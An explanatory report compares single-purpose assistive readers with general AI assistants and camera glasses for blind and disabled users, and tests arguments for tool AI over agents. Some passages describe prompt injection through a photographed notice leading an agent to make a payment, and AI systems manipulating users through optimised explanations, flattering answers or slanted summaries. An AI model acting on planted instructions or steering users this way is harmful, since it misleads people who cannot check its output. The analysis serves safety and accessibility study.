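# Single-purpose tools or general AI assistants for people who depend on them for access

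## What are the two kinds of device, and who depends on them?

Assistive technology is equipment or software that maintains or improves what a disabled person can do. Examples include white canes, hearing aids and wheelchairs, as well as screen readers, which read aloud what is on a computer screen, and speech-generating devices, which speak words that the user selects or types. Much of this technology provides access, meaning the ability to get information, communicate or act where a disability and its surroundings would otherwise prevent it. For a long time, a person who wanted print read aloud or a conversation captioned usually got a device or program for that one job. Since about 2023, many disabled people have used general AI products for the same jobs, mainly chatbots that accept photographs and camera glasses that look like ordinary eyewear.

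Most of the evidence on this change concerns blindness and low vision. *Smart glasses find purpose among blind users* (Urbain, 2026) cites an estimate that 43 million people worldwide are blind and another 295 million have moderate to severe visual impairment. Deaf people who read automatic captions, people who speak through a device and people who cannot use a keyboard face a similar choice between single-purpose and general products.

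### A medicine label, read two ways

A blind person who wants to know the dose on a bottle of tablets can use a dedicated reader such as the OrCam MyEye, a small camera that clips magnetically to a pair of glasses. The wearer points at the text, and the device takes a picture and reads the words aloud without an internet connection, according to *MyEye Pro*, a product page from the retailer MaxiAids. The device uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns printed text in an image into digital text. The software finds the print in the picture, corrects for tilt, matches the shapes to letters and digits, and joins them into lines, which a speech synthesiser then speaks. A simpler model, the MyEye Smart, also does all its processing offline on the device, according to *OrCam MyEye Smart*, a product page from the seller New England Low Vision and Blindness. Barring errors, the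 wearer hears the label's own words in order, so if the pharmacy's address comes before the dose, the wearer hears the address first.

The other option is a pair of camera glasses with a general assistant, such as the Ray-Ban Meta. The wearer presses a button or speaks a wake phrase and asks what dose is on the label. The glasses record the question, take a photograph, and send both to the wearer's phone, which forwards them over the internet to the company's servers. There a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, converts the photograph into a series of numbers and processes them together with the words of the question. It generates the reply a fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the image, the question and the reply so far. The wearer hears the reply through the glasses, something like "one tablet twice a day", and can then ask whether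 to take it with food.

This second chain can fail in more ways because it depends on the phone's battery, the mobile signal, the server and the user's account. It also has no separate step that outputs only the label's text. The answer can be a quotation, a summary or an inference, and the wearer cannot tell which by listening. But this chain can pick out the one fact the wearer wants from a crowded label, which plain OCR cannot do.

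The devices differ most in what else they can do. The MyEye Smart reads text but does not recognise faces, colours or banknotes, as RNIB, the British sight-loss charity that sells it, warns buyers. The more expensive MyEye Pro recognises all three, along with products and barcodes, and tells the time. Aberystwyth University's *OrCam MyEye Pro* lists no other functions. Meta (2026) advertises its own glasses for phone calls, music, audiobooks, messages, photographs, video, live translation, calendar management and restaurant suggestions, with regular software updates to add more. The wearer can also ask the assistant anything, though it may not answer well.

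A bounded tool is a device or program limited by design to one function or a few fixed ones. A general assistant is an AI product that takes open-ended requests and has no preset range of functions. The limits on a bounded tool can come from its hardware, its software, or whoever pays for it. For example, US Medicare at one time covered speech-generating devices only if they had no other function.

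Neither term specifies who a product is for. Envision, a Dutch company, sells glasses for blind people that run on several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, as Urbain reports, so they are both purpose-built and general. OrCam's *Empowering Accessibility with AI* includes a MyEye 3 Pro with an AI assistant in the current range, so the best-known maker of bounded readers now sells a less bounded device. A general device may also lack a particular function. The Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which Gangwar (2026) described at its September launch in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*, has a general assistant but no camera, so it can't read a medicine label.

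### Narrow or general, tool or agent

Discussions of AI safety often confuse how many things a system can do with whether it takes actions. Tool AI gives a person information to consider and takes no action itself. An agent takes actions to pursue a goal, with little or no approval of each step. Either kind can be narrow or general, and access technology includes examples of all four combinations.

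| | Tool: informs its user | Agent: acts for its user |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | OCR reader; captioning app | Guide robot that leads a person along a route |
| **General** | Chatbot that only describes and answers | Computer-use agent that operates a browser or desktop |

A guide robot chooses a path, turns, slows and stops while a person holds on to it, without anyone approving each movement, but it cannot send an email or spend money. A chatbot that only describes can answer questions about photographs of things as different as a rash, a contract and a child's drawing, but it takes no action beyond answering.

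Computer-use agents, which read a screen and then click and type on it, appeal to people who cannot operate a mouse or whose screen reader fails on a badly made website. They also need access to accounts, files and sometimes payment. An attacker can try to exploit that access through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, image or message that an AI system mistakes for its user's instructions. The standard precaution in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. An offline OCR reader needs little more than a camera and a speaker, so it follows the rule almost automatically. The rule is much harder to apply to an assistant whose tasks nobody can list beforehand.

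The difference between a tool and an agent depends partly on how much the user approves, and software can change a device from one to the other. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal AI agent in September 2026. A user can ask Muse to send an email or find a deal on a purchase. Schenck (2026) explains in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that it makes its own plan and carries out the task once authorised, while a separate agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing online without approval. About two weeks later, Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* that the agent would move to eyewear, with booking a flight while jogging as the example. Siddiqui (2026), in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant*, reported on leaked tests of Muse as the default assistant on the glasses and of a payment wallet for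 it.

A person who bought the glasses to hear labels and menus could find an agent on the same pair without buying anything new. This is called capability creep, the gradual addition of functions to a device beyond those it was adopted for.

### Dependence and convenience

A person depends on a device for a task when they have no equally good way to do it without the device. Otherwise, the device is a convenience. Aaron Preece, who is blind and edits *AccessWorld*, the magazine of the American Foundation for the Blind, told Urbain that smart glasses just tell sighted people what they already see. If the glasses fail, a sighted wearer can still read the label on a bottle.

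A blind wearer usually has another way to get the same help, such as a neighbour, a talking label from the pharmacy or an old reader in a drawer. That alternative is as good as the device only if it is as quick and private, is available at midnight, and can be used for the fifth time that day without wearing out someone's patience. *Use of Wearable Devices and Generative AI in the Workplace* (McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson, 2026) reports that one survey participant used AI to read papers that a four-year-old brought home from school and to identify packages and clothing. The participant had previously needed a sighted person for these tasks, which was a worse option.

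Dependence in this sense varies with the person, the function and the setting. Someone may need smart glasses to read street signs but use them for music only for pleasure. A person with low vision may be able to read a label with a magnifier at the kitchen table but need a camera to read it in a dim shop. A hard-of-hearing person can lip-read across a table and still be unable to follow a meeting of twelve without captions. People who cannot speak may have no voice other than their speech device.

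Alternatives can also share a point of failure. Be My Eyes is a free app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Meta has built it into the glasses, so a volunteer can see from the wearer's viewpoint and help sort the mail. If the glasses fail, the wearer loses both the AI and the volunteer's help through them, but can still use the app on a phone.

Lock-in differs from dependence. Users are locked in when leaving a product is so difficult that they stay even when it gets worse. Someone can depend completely on having print read aloud and still be free to switch to another reading tool. The problem is worst for people who depend on a function and are also locked in to the product that provides it.

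McDonnall and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much people depended on smart glasses by late 2024. Of the 24 people in their sample who used smart glasses at work, 14 rated them important or higher for work, and 19 did so for life outside it. Only two rated them "essential" for work, and two for life outside it. Five considered them unimportant at work. These users had established routines and other assistive technology, so their ratings may not reflect how much people with fewer resources depend on the glasses. The ratings do suggest that most users at the time valued the glasses but could manage without them. The glasses and people's habits around them may have changed in the two years since.

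### Why general products won users

The MyEye Pro costs about seventeen times as much as the new Meta Adventurer. *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (Gangwar, 2026) lists starting prices of $249 for the Adventurer and $449 for the third-generation Ray-Ban Meta. RNIB's *Orcam MyEye Smart* notes that blind buyers in Britain can avoid value-added tax on specially designed products, which takes £540 off the price of that model.

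| Device | Kind | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrCam MyEye Pro | Purpose-built, bounded | $4,250 | MaxiAids |
| OrCam MyEye Smart | Purpose-built, bounded | £3,240, or £2,700 without tax | RNIB |
| Envision, made with Solos | Purpose-built, general | $699 with a year's software, then $10 a month | Urbain |
| EchoVision | Purpose-built, general | $599 at launch, plus AI subscription | Urbain |
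| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Mainstream, general | From $449 | Gangwar |
| Meta Adventurer | Mainstream, general | From $249 | Gangwar |

The sticker price of the mainstream glasses slightly understates their cost, because their assistant also needs a smartphone and a data connection. Some users get the glasses free. In August 2026, *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses to blind and visually impaired* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta was donating 15,000 Ray-Ban Metas to an Irish sight-loss charity. In the United States, the American Council of the Blind gives Meta glasses to eligible veterans who are legally blind, and a Meta grant pays for its demonstrations, office hours and individual support (American Council of the Blind, *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*).

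Range of functions is another attraction. Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues (2025), in *AIDEN*, complain that many assistive tools each perform a single function, which forces blind users to switch between apps and ways of working. They add that special headsets cost more and can carry a stigma. They were designing a competing phone app that reads text, describes scenes and guides the hand to an object by vibration, so they had reason to stress the faults of existing tools. When they tried the Ray-Ban Meta, a mainstream product, it could answer questions about an image, but they found no guided search for objects and no vibration to guide the user.

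Hands-free use matters a great deal to someone who already has a cane or a dog's harness in one hand. Preece observed that phone app users have to point the phone in the right direction, and that a camera on the head is more intuitive. This favors glasses over phones, but it applies to the OrCam as much as to the Ray-Ban.

McDonnall and colleagues argue that a mainstream device does not make its user stand out. When they asked the 24 smart-glasses users why they had adopted the device, three mentioned that it was a mainstream product, four mentioned hands-free use, six mentioned affordability, and 18 named some kind of feature. Reading was the main task, with 20 users. Nine used the glasses to get remote help from a sighted person, and six used them for navigation.

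The makers of purpose-built glasses still have a case despite these reasons. Agiga, the Californian start-up behind EchoVision, developed its glasses with blind users, including the musician Stevie Wonder. Their camera has a 110-degree view, which the company says captures 50 per cent more than other smart glasses. A wide view helps a wearer who cannot tell whether a label is in the frame. Envision's glasses can describe the surroundings continuously, without a new request each time. However, the company's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, advised against smart glasses as a primary navigation aid when he spoke to Urbain, because even a small margin of error in detecting obstacles can have serious consequences. OrCam offers a device that works offline, while no mainstream assistant in the table can answer questions about an image without a connection.

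These companies lack sales volume. "You cannot be both affordable and only serving a niche," Mahadevan said, and Envision now prefers to write software that runs on other firms' glasses. HumanWare, an older specialist that makes braille devices and magnifiers, is even closer to the mainstream. It belongs to EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and the support menu on HumanWare's *AI Smart Glasses for Vision Loss* (2026) lists those glasses among HumanWare's own products.

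### How many people have changed over

The survey by McDonnall and colleagues is the best available count, at least for people in work. They surveyed a panel of workers with visual impairments in the United States and Canada four times between 2021 and 2024. The last round, from October to December 2024, had 254 participants. The share who used a wearable device at work had risen from 5.4 per cent in 2021 to 10.2 per cent. Of the 24 smart-glasses users, 16 had Meta's, eight had Envision's and six had OrCam's, with some owning more than one type. In roughly the preceding year, 34 panel members had acquired 36 pairs of smart glasses for use in any setting, 27 of them Meta's. The researchers had not seen a new technology adopted so widely in the four years of the study.

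Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had spread much further. Two-thirds of the respondents (166 of 249) used it at work. The most common tool was Be My AI, the image-describing assistant in the Be My Eyes app, used by 40 per cent. About 42 per cent used a general product such as ChatGPT, compared with 27 per cent of the general population in a separate survey from the same period. Of the 166 users, 79 used both general products and AI within assistive technology, 61 used only the assistive kind and 26 used only the general kind. Of the 83 who used none at work, 31 said one reason was that they were not allowed to.

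These percentages are probably too high for visually impaired workers as a whole. The participants were volunteers, three-fifths were totally blind and nearly half had a graduate or professional degree, and people with more severe impairments were more likely to use both technologies. The figure for glasses may instead be too low, because the question was about blindness-specific technology and a few owners of Meta glasses did not tick the box. Use still varied with income even though cheaper glasses were available, with 5.6 per cent of those earning under $40,000 a year using smart glasses at work, compared with 17 per cent of those earning $80,000 or more. McDonnall and colleagues want employment agencies to treat the glasses as a reasonable accommodation, the American term for a reasonable adjustment, which is a change an organisation must make so that a disabled person is not disadvantaged.

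The survey does not show people replacing a dedicated device with a general one, and the researchers did not record which wearables the panel used in 2021. Among the 215 people who answered both the first and last rounds, 12 had used a wearable at work in 2021 and 21 did in 2024. Only four used one in both years, so 17 of the 2024 users were new and eight of the 2021 users had stopped. The researchers did not ask those eight why they stopped.

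Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3 per cent of their devices, most often in the first year or after five years of use. Four factors were associated with abandonment: the user had little say in the choice, the device was easy to obtain, it performed poorly, or the user's needs or priorities had changed. The last factor favours general assistants, since a device with fixed functions cannot adapt when its owner changes jobs or loses more sight. But the survey predates camera glasses by decades and covered several categories of equipment, and respondents abandoned mobility aids more often than the other categories. It also gives no abandonment rate for general products for comparison.

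Easy procurement is on that list, which is a problem for a company giving away thousands of pairs of glasses. A free pair that somebody else chose already meets two of the four conditions. Training may offset this. Most wearable users in an earlier round of the McDonnall panel said they needed training, so the American Council of the Blind's support sessions are a sensible addition to its giveaway. Nobody has published how many of the donated glasses are still in use.

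## Does the case for tool AI over agents hold when the user cannot check the output?

Camera glasses that only answer questions are tool AI. They read out the dose on a medicine bottle, and the wearer decides whether to take it. Many writers on AI safety consider such systems safer than agents, but their reasons depend on the user being able to check the output. A blind person who asks what a label says usually cannot read it to check the answer.

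### Karnofsky's argument for tools

The best-known case for tools came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute planned for AI agents and neglected tools.

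His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal that it could serve by tricking the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that, in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the two steps and leave out the instruction to act.

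As a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system displays its results and does not act on them.
2. A person can examine the results before anything happens.
3. The person can decline them.
4. So the system's mistakes stay correctable.

Karnofsky also argued that a tool has no motive to deceive. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad answer first, but it would not do so to bring about some outcome. If he was right, a tool won't trick its user, but it can still make mistakes, such as reading 5 milligrams as 50. Users can protect themselves from those only by checking the answer and refusing to act on it if it is wrong.

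### Objections about explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, objected the same year that "show the user a plan" is easy to write in English but very hard to program. A tool that plans at a superhuman level needs a model of the world, a way to search among far more plans than it can list, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to explain its choice. An agent needs most of the same parts, and designers can get them wrong in the same ways.

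Explaining an AI's answer is itself hard. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer. Designers could tell the system to choose whatever explanation leaves the user best informed or best off, but then the user's reaction becomes part of what the system optimises. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, is told that death is certain and near, and commits suicide. The system has succeeded by its own measure, because the disease is gone at no cost.

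In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, allows for some difference in safety between tools and agents. He claims only that the mathematics gets little easier when the designer calls the system a tool.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012), a researcher on AI risk, noted that a clever plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or typing a certain sequence of commands, so the person choosing between plans could judge only the summaries. People also could not train the system by picking out its best summaries, because they would not know what was being summarized. They could do spot checks at most. Armstrong did find one real advantage in tools, which is that someone who carries out a plan step by step can stop when it starts to go wrong. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

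Both men had superhuman planners in mind, and much of what they feared has little to do with a device that describes photographs. But Armstrong's remark about summaries applies closely to camera glasses. The assistant summarises a picture that the wearer cannot see, so the wearer cannot tell by listening which of two descriptions is better.

### Why tools may turn into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not stick to tools even if tools were safe. The economic part of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one part of it speeds up. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the overall speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the delay, so the gain from removing them grows.

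Eventually the person may also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human choices at first improved the play. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People also check a system less as they come to trust it, and they lose the skill to check, as drivers who follow satellite navigation do. Firms and armies that remove the person therefore tend to beat those that do not. Customers also favor removing the person, because they want the result rather than instructions for getting it.

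Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what data to look at, or test its own ideas, learns more than one that studies a fixed collection. The Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also behave as a tool whenever acting would not help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

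A systems administrator in the 2012 discussion described the same drift on a small scale. Once a script answers a question reliably, people let it act on the answer, and then let it run unattended.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security to stop them. That may be right as advice, but Gwern was predicting what people would actually do, and events have supported that prediction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) cites ChatGPT's agent mode and Microsoft's Copilot in Windows, which can observe a screen and control the keyboard and mouse. It contrasts these with narrow agents, such as an airline's booking assistant that can only look up tickets and issue refunds.

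### What later proposals restrict

Three later writers each proposed restricting a different aspect of AI systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed building AI as a large collection of services, each with its own task. Limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge, so a translation service can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. Drexler restricts the range of each system but allows some of them to be agents. He also argued that a system optimised for the results of its advice has reason to manipulate the client, whereas one that sets out options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks need not. He warned that competition could still favour perversely appealing messages.

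In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argue that a dangerous loss of control requires all three. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate how probable an answer is. It could take questions on any subject. For narrow agents such as self-driving cars, they instead suggest confining both the system's knowledge and its actions to one field.

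Today's chatbots do not meet this standard even when they only describe things, because developers tune them on human ratings, which by this account gives them a goal. A user who cannot see the picture being described may not be able to tell a true answer from one that is only pleasing.

A sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), puts the proposal into mathematical form. It describes a training process that never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The training data also keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say without imitating them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does more than a set amount of harm, because harm on that scale would take coordinated errors across many questions and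 nothing in the training pushes towards them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, such as a misread dose.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent systems that have all three. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least troublesome, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful, he argues, but need much more management. His chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, allows general "oracles" that only answer questions. For systems with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

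| Proposal | Restricts action? | Restricts range? | Implication for a general assistant that only describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes | No | Acceptable |
| Drexler | No | Yes, task by task | Better as separate services for reading, describing and so on |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, and goals too | Only for narrow agents | Acceptable if developers train it only to predict |
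| Aguirre | Only alongside generality and intelligence | Only alongside autonomy and intelligence | Acceptable with careful management |

All of these writers would accept an offline label reader, because it is narrow and takes no action. A general assistant that only describes things is a harder case. Most of the writers would accept it because it does not act, but they say little about users who have to believe its descriptions.

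### The premises when the user depends on the output

Withholding the ability to act from an assistant protects a blind user as it protects anyone else. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that a model on its own can produce unsafe text, while one that can read files, write code and search the web can turn a small control error into an unwanted action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model that is safe when it only writes may become unsafe once it can operate other software. If camera glasses photograph a notice containing hidden instructions, an assistant that only describes can at worst give a false description, while one with access to the wearer's bank account could make a payment.

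Even when users cannot check a tool's output, it takes effect through their actions. Gwern observes that navigation apps do not steer cars, yet they redirect so many drivers that they change the traffic. Similarly, a person who hears "two tablets" from a tool and takes two may be acting without judging what they heard. The person still adds some protection, because they act at human speed, one thing at a time, and would probably balk at twenty tablets.

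A driver who uses Google Maps can compare other routes and the traffic on them, and then look at the road. Someone who uses camera glasses to read a label usually hears one answer, with no confidence score or alternatives. They can ask for more detail, but it comes from the same model and often from the same photograph, and they cannot see the label to check it.

Other disabilities weaken the argument for tools in different ways. A deaf person reading captions can watch the speaker's face and notice a sentence that makes no sense, but may miss an error that leaves the sentence plausible, such as "can" in place of "can't". Someone whose speech device expands a few typed words into a sentence knows what they meant and can easily spot an error, but checking takes several seconds, and the conversation may have moved on by then. A person who cannot use their hands may see everything on the screen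 but still be slow to press "cancel".

**Declining them.** The right to refuse an answer is worth less to someone with nowhere else to go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer is worth 10 points to the user, acting on a wrong one costs 40, and the best alternative to the assistant is worth A. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, accepting it is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average. The user does better to accept whenever

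p > (40 + A) / 50.

A person whose alternative is asking a helpful neighbour (A = 9 points) should accept only answers that are at least 98 per cent likely to be right. With no alternative (A = 0), the threshold falls to 80 per cent. If going without an answer does harm, such as a missed dose, A might be −10 and the threshold 60 per cent. All three people are equally careful, but those with worse alternatives accept a greater risk of a wrong answer because refusing is worse for them.

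A system can also decline to answer on the user's behalf. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a filter withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a set amount. Suppose a doubtful reading of a label carries a 3 per cent risk of harm. For someone who can easily get another reading, silence might carry a 1 per cent risk, so the answer triples the risk. For someone who would otherwise guess, silence might carry a 10 per cent risk, so the doubtful answer is safer. The filter can handle both cases properly only if it has information about each person's alternatives.

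People can correct a mistake only if they find out about it, and Karnofsky himself expected complex plans without feedback to fail. Everyday tasks differ greatly in how much feedback they give. A user who boards the wrong bus will probably find out within a few stops, and one who opens a tin of peaches by mistake will notice at once. A wrong dose may be discovered when it causes illness, or never. A user who is wrongly told that a shirt is clean may wear the stain all day without anyone mentioning it.

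An assistant that only describes a photograph aloud can still steer the user's choices, because it has to leave things out. If it sums up a menu as mostly burgers with a few salads, the user is unlikely to order the fish. Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit an option's drawback or present the option in the most attractive light. Keep the Future Human predicts that assistants supplied by technology companies will replace search engines and feeds as a channel for persuasion and advertising. A speech from the University of Oxford (2026) also compares assistants to recommender systems, which by some estimates steer about 14 billion hours of human attention a day. The speaker adds that a flattering chatbot could shift people's preferences without any attacker planting a prompt.

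None of these authors documents deliberate steering in an access product, but a clumsy summary can mislead users unintentionally. An OCR reader that speaks every line in order has much less room to steer or mislead them. The difference comes from its narrow range, since the general assistant takes no more action than the OCR reader does. Drexler's kind of restriction, which limits range, therefore protects users here, while Karnofsky's, which limits action, does not.

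### Other ways to check

Blind people can partly check an answer about a medicine label without seeing it. They can feel the shape of the bottle, shake it to tell tablets from liquid, or put a rubber band round one of two similar boxes. They know what their doctor prescribed, so "take ten tablets hourly" would sound wrong. They can also turn the bottle and ask again, try an offline reader, or call a sighted volunteer.

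A second check helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If two checks each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. If both rely on the same blurred photograph, they may miss nearly the same errors, so the second adds little. Products with different brand names can also share a source. Envision's glasses run partly on an OpenAI model, so a wearer who checks them against ChatGPT may be consulting the same supplier twice. An OCR reader or a volunteer is a more independent check. Users can also rely on touch and context to tell shampoo from cough mixture, but not 5 milligrams from 50.

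Another reply is that sighted people rely on unchecked output all the time. Few drivers compare routes by hand, and nobody inspects the billions of positions behind a chess computer's move. A sighted tourist who can't read Japanese and points a translation app at a medicine box depends on it much as a blind person depends on camera glasses at home. The weakness in Karnofsky's argument therefore applies to anyone who relies on output they don't check, whether they are blind or sighted.

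The tourist needs the app only for a fortnight and for one kind of text, while a blind person may need descriptions every day, for post, food, clothes and money. A sighted driver who stops checking can start again when something looks odd. One advantage of mainstream products is that millions of sighted customers may notice and report mistakes that a blind user would miss. But those customers rarely ask their glasses to read a pill bottle, and they can see whether the label is in the frame.

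### People who need the system to act

Karnofsky's tool AI gives advice and leaves the user to act on it, which some people cannot do. Advice to click the blue button is of little use to someone who cannot operate a mouse, so a system that only advises may give this person no access at all.

Gwern's reasoning about delay is stronger here than in most of the examples Gwern gives. Suppose that booking a train ticket takes two minutes of choosing and three minutes of clicking. An agent that does the clicking makes the job two and a half times faster. A person who picks out each letter and button with a single switch might need 58 minutes for the same clicks, so the agent makes the job thirty times faster. If the agent asks for ten approvals and each takes this person half a minute, the job is less than nine times faster. The people who benefit most from an agent therefore have the strongest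 reason to turn off its approval requests. Approvals are also less reliable for someone with a tremor, because an accidental tap can count as consent.

Bengio and colleagues use a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost entirely paralysed, as their example of a complete lack of affordances (available actions). Many people with the syndrome can blink or move their eyes, and with a letter board or an eye-tracking computer they can hold conversations and give instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system confined to an isolated computer can similarly act through the people who talk to it. A rule that stops a computer from acting also restricts anyone who acts mainly through that computer.

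Agents are less appealing when people value doing the task themselves. Most people only want the groceries, so an agent can do the shopping, but someone who speaks through a device wants to say things themselves. A system that speaks for them faster may say something they did not mean. Competition also works differently when charities, insurers and employers choose the product instead of the user. Gwern's claim that acting makes systems more intelligent mostly concerns training, so it does not justify letting a finished device spend its owner's money. Voice-control software is a middle course. It clicks exactly what its user names, so it acts without pursuing a goal, but it is slow.

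If Gwern's argument is right, people who cannot use standard interfaces should adopt agents earlier than others and approve fewer of the agents' steps. Usage data could test this prediction.

### Which conclusions follow

Difficulty checking output is not a general reason to prefer agents. An agent must interpret a screen or photograph before it acts, so it can make the same mistakes as an assistant that only describes what it sees, and then act on them. Some actions are easier to check than descriptions, though. A person holding a guide robot's handle can feel each turn and let go. A blind shopper can feel that a parcel contains a teapot instead of a kettle, but only after the agent has paid for it.

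The case against agents also doesn't show that a single-purpose reading device is safer than a general assistant, because neither takes actions. Which is safer depends on how often each is wrong and how often its user notices the errors.

A tool for someone who cannot check its output needs to make up for some of the missing scrutiny. It could read the exact words on request and make clear that it is quoting, or give the second most likely reading along with the first. Calibrated probabilities of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose would also help. A wearer who hears that the label reads 5 milligrams, with 70 per cent confidence, knows to look for another reader. The figure is useful only if such answers are right about 70 per cent of the time. A single user can hardly establish that, so developers and outside testers would have to. A talking label from the pharmacy also makes the assistant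 safer to use without changing it, because the wearer can reject a doubtful answer and listen to the label instead.

The argument does not justify limiting disabled people to tools either. When they need software to act for them, a narrow agent, like the airline's booking assistant, offers much of the benefit of a general one with fewer ways to go wrong. Aguirre's demand for a stated probability of failure matters most to people who cannot stop an agent quickly. Someone with a mouse can step in when an agent picks the wrong flight, but a switch user may need a minute to reach the cancel button, and the agent may have bought the ticket by then.

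## Which kind of device makes errors that its user can catch?

A blind user can catch a misread label if the misreading sounds wrong. OCR readers tend to fail this way, usually by speaking gibberish or leaving text out. A vision-language model can instead produce a fluent, plausible sentence that is false. However, the best general models now misread fewer characters than ordinary OCR software, so an OCR reader's errors may be easier to catch but more numerous.

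### Why the errors sound different

If glare hides part of a letter, OCR software picks the character with the closest shape. "Tablets" may become "tab1ets", which a speech synthesiser pronounces as something like "tab one ets". Traditional OCR makes little use of which words are likely to come next, so it doesn't replace the error with a plausible word, and the user hears nonsense and tries again.

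A vision-language model reads text by using both the image and the likely wording. This helps with a smudged letter, because the rest of the sentence usually makes the letter clear. But when the printed text is unusual, the model can replace it with more likely wording.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens. They took passages of web text, scrambled the inner letters of some words (as in "prbolem"), printed the result clearly and had 15 systems copy it out. On clean English pages, the small general model Qwen3.5-4B got 0.35 per cent of words wrong and the free OCR program Tesseract 0.40 per cent. On the scrambled words, Tesseract's error rate rose to 0.69 per cent and Qwen's to 3 per cent. In 27 per cent of its errors on those words, Qwen wrote the original word, correctly spelled, which Tesseract never did. Qwen also made six times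 as many errors as before on the words that the researchers had not scrambled.

The researchers then looked inside a related model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while it read single words. It put more weight on the part of the image showing the word when the word was scrambled than when it was intact, so it was not skipping the word. Whether it rewrote a scrambled word depended on how much the scrambling changed its internal representation of the word. Of the 20 words it rewrote, 19 came from the quarter of cases with the least change. The model rewrote up to 10 per cent of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. This is mildly reassuring because many drug names are that long, but the test used ordinary web text, not drug names or doses.

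Errors in numbers are hard to catch with both kinds of system. If an OCR reader drops the zero from 50 mg, or the point from 2.5 mg, the user hears a dose that sounds normal. Context does little to help a vision-language model read the number correctly, because 5 mg and 50 mg are both plausible. OCR can also skip the line that begins "do not", or misread one letter and produce a different real word. The user can't detect any of these errors from spelling or grammar.

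A product's range of functions is only a rough guide to how its errors will sound. In the scrambled-word test, olmOCR, a vision-language model built only to read documents, was the system most prone to restoring the original word, doing so in 59 per cent of its errors. The general-purpose Gemini-3-Flash never did. If the maker of a single-purpose reader replaced its OCR software with a model like olmOCR, the device would still only read text, but its owner could no longer rely on errors sounding wrong.

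### Counting unnoticed errors

For safety, the important quantity is the number of errors that get past the user:

unnoticed errors = uses × error rate × share not noticed

The table works this out for two devices, with invented figures.

| | Error rate | Share noticed | Noticed errors per 100 uses | Unnoticed errors per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tool | 5% | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| General assistant | 2% | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

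The assistant makes fewer than half as many errors as the bounded tool, but its user misses more of them. If the user noticed half of the assistant's errors, it would match the bounded tool at one unnoticed error per 100 uses (2 per cent × 50 per cent). However, the bounded tool's user hears nonsense four times in every 100 uses and has to start again.

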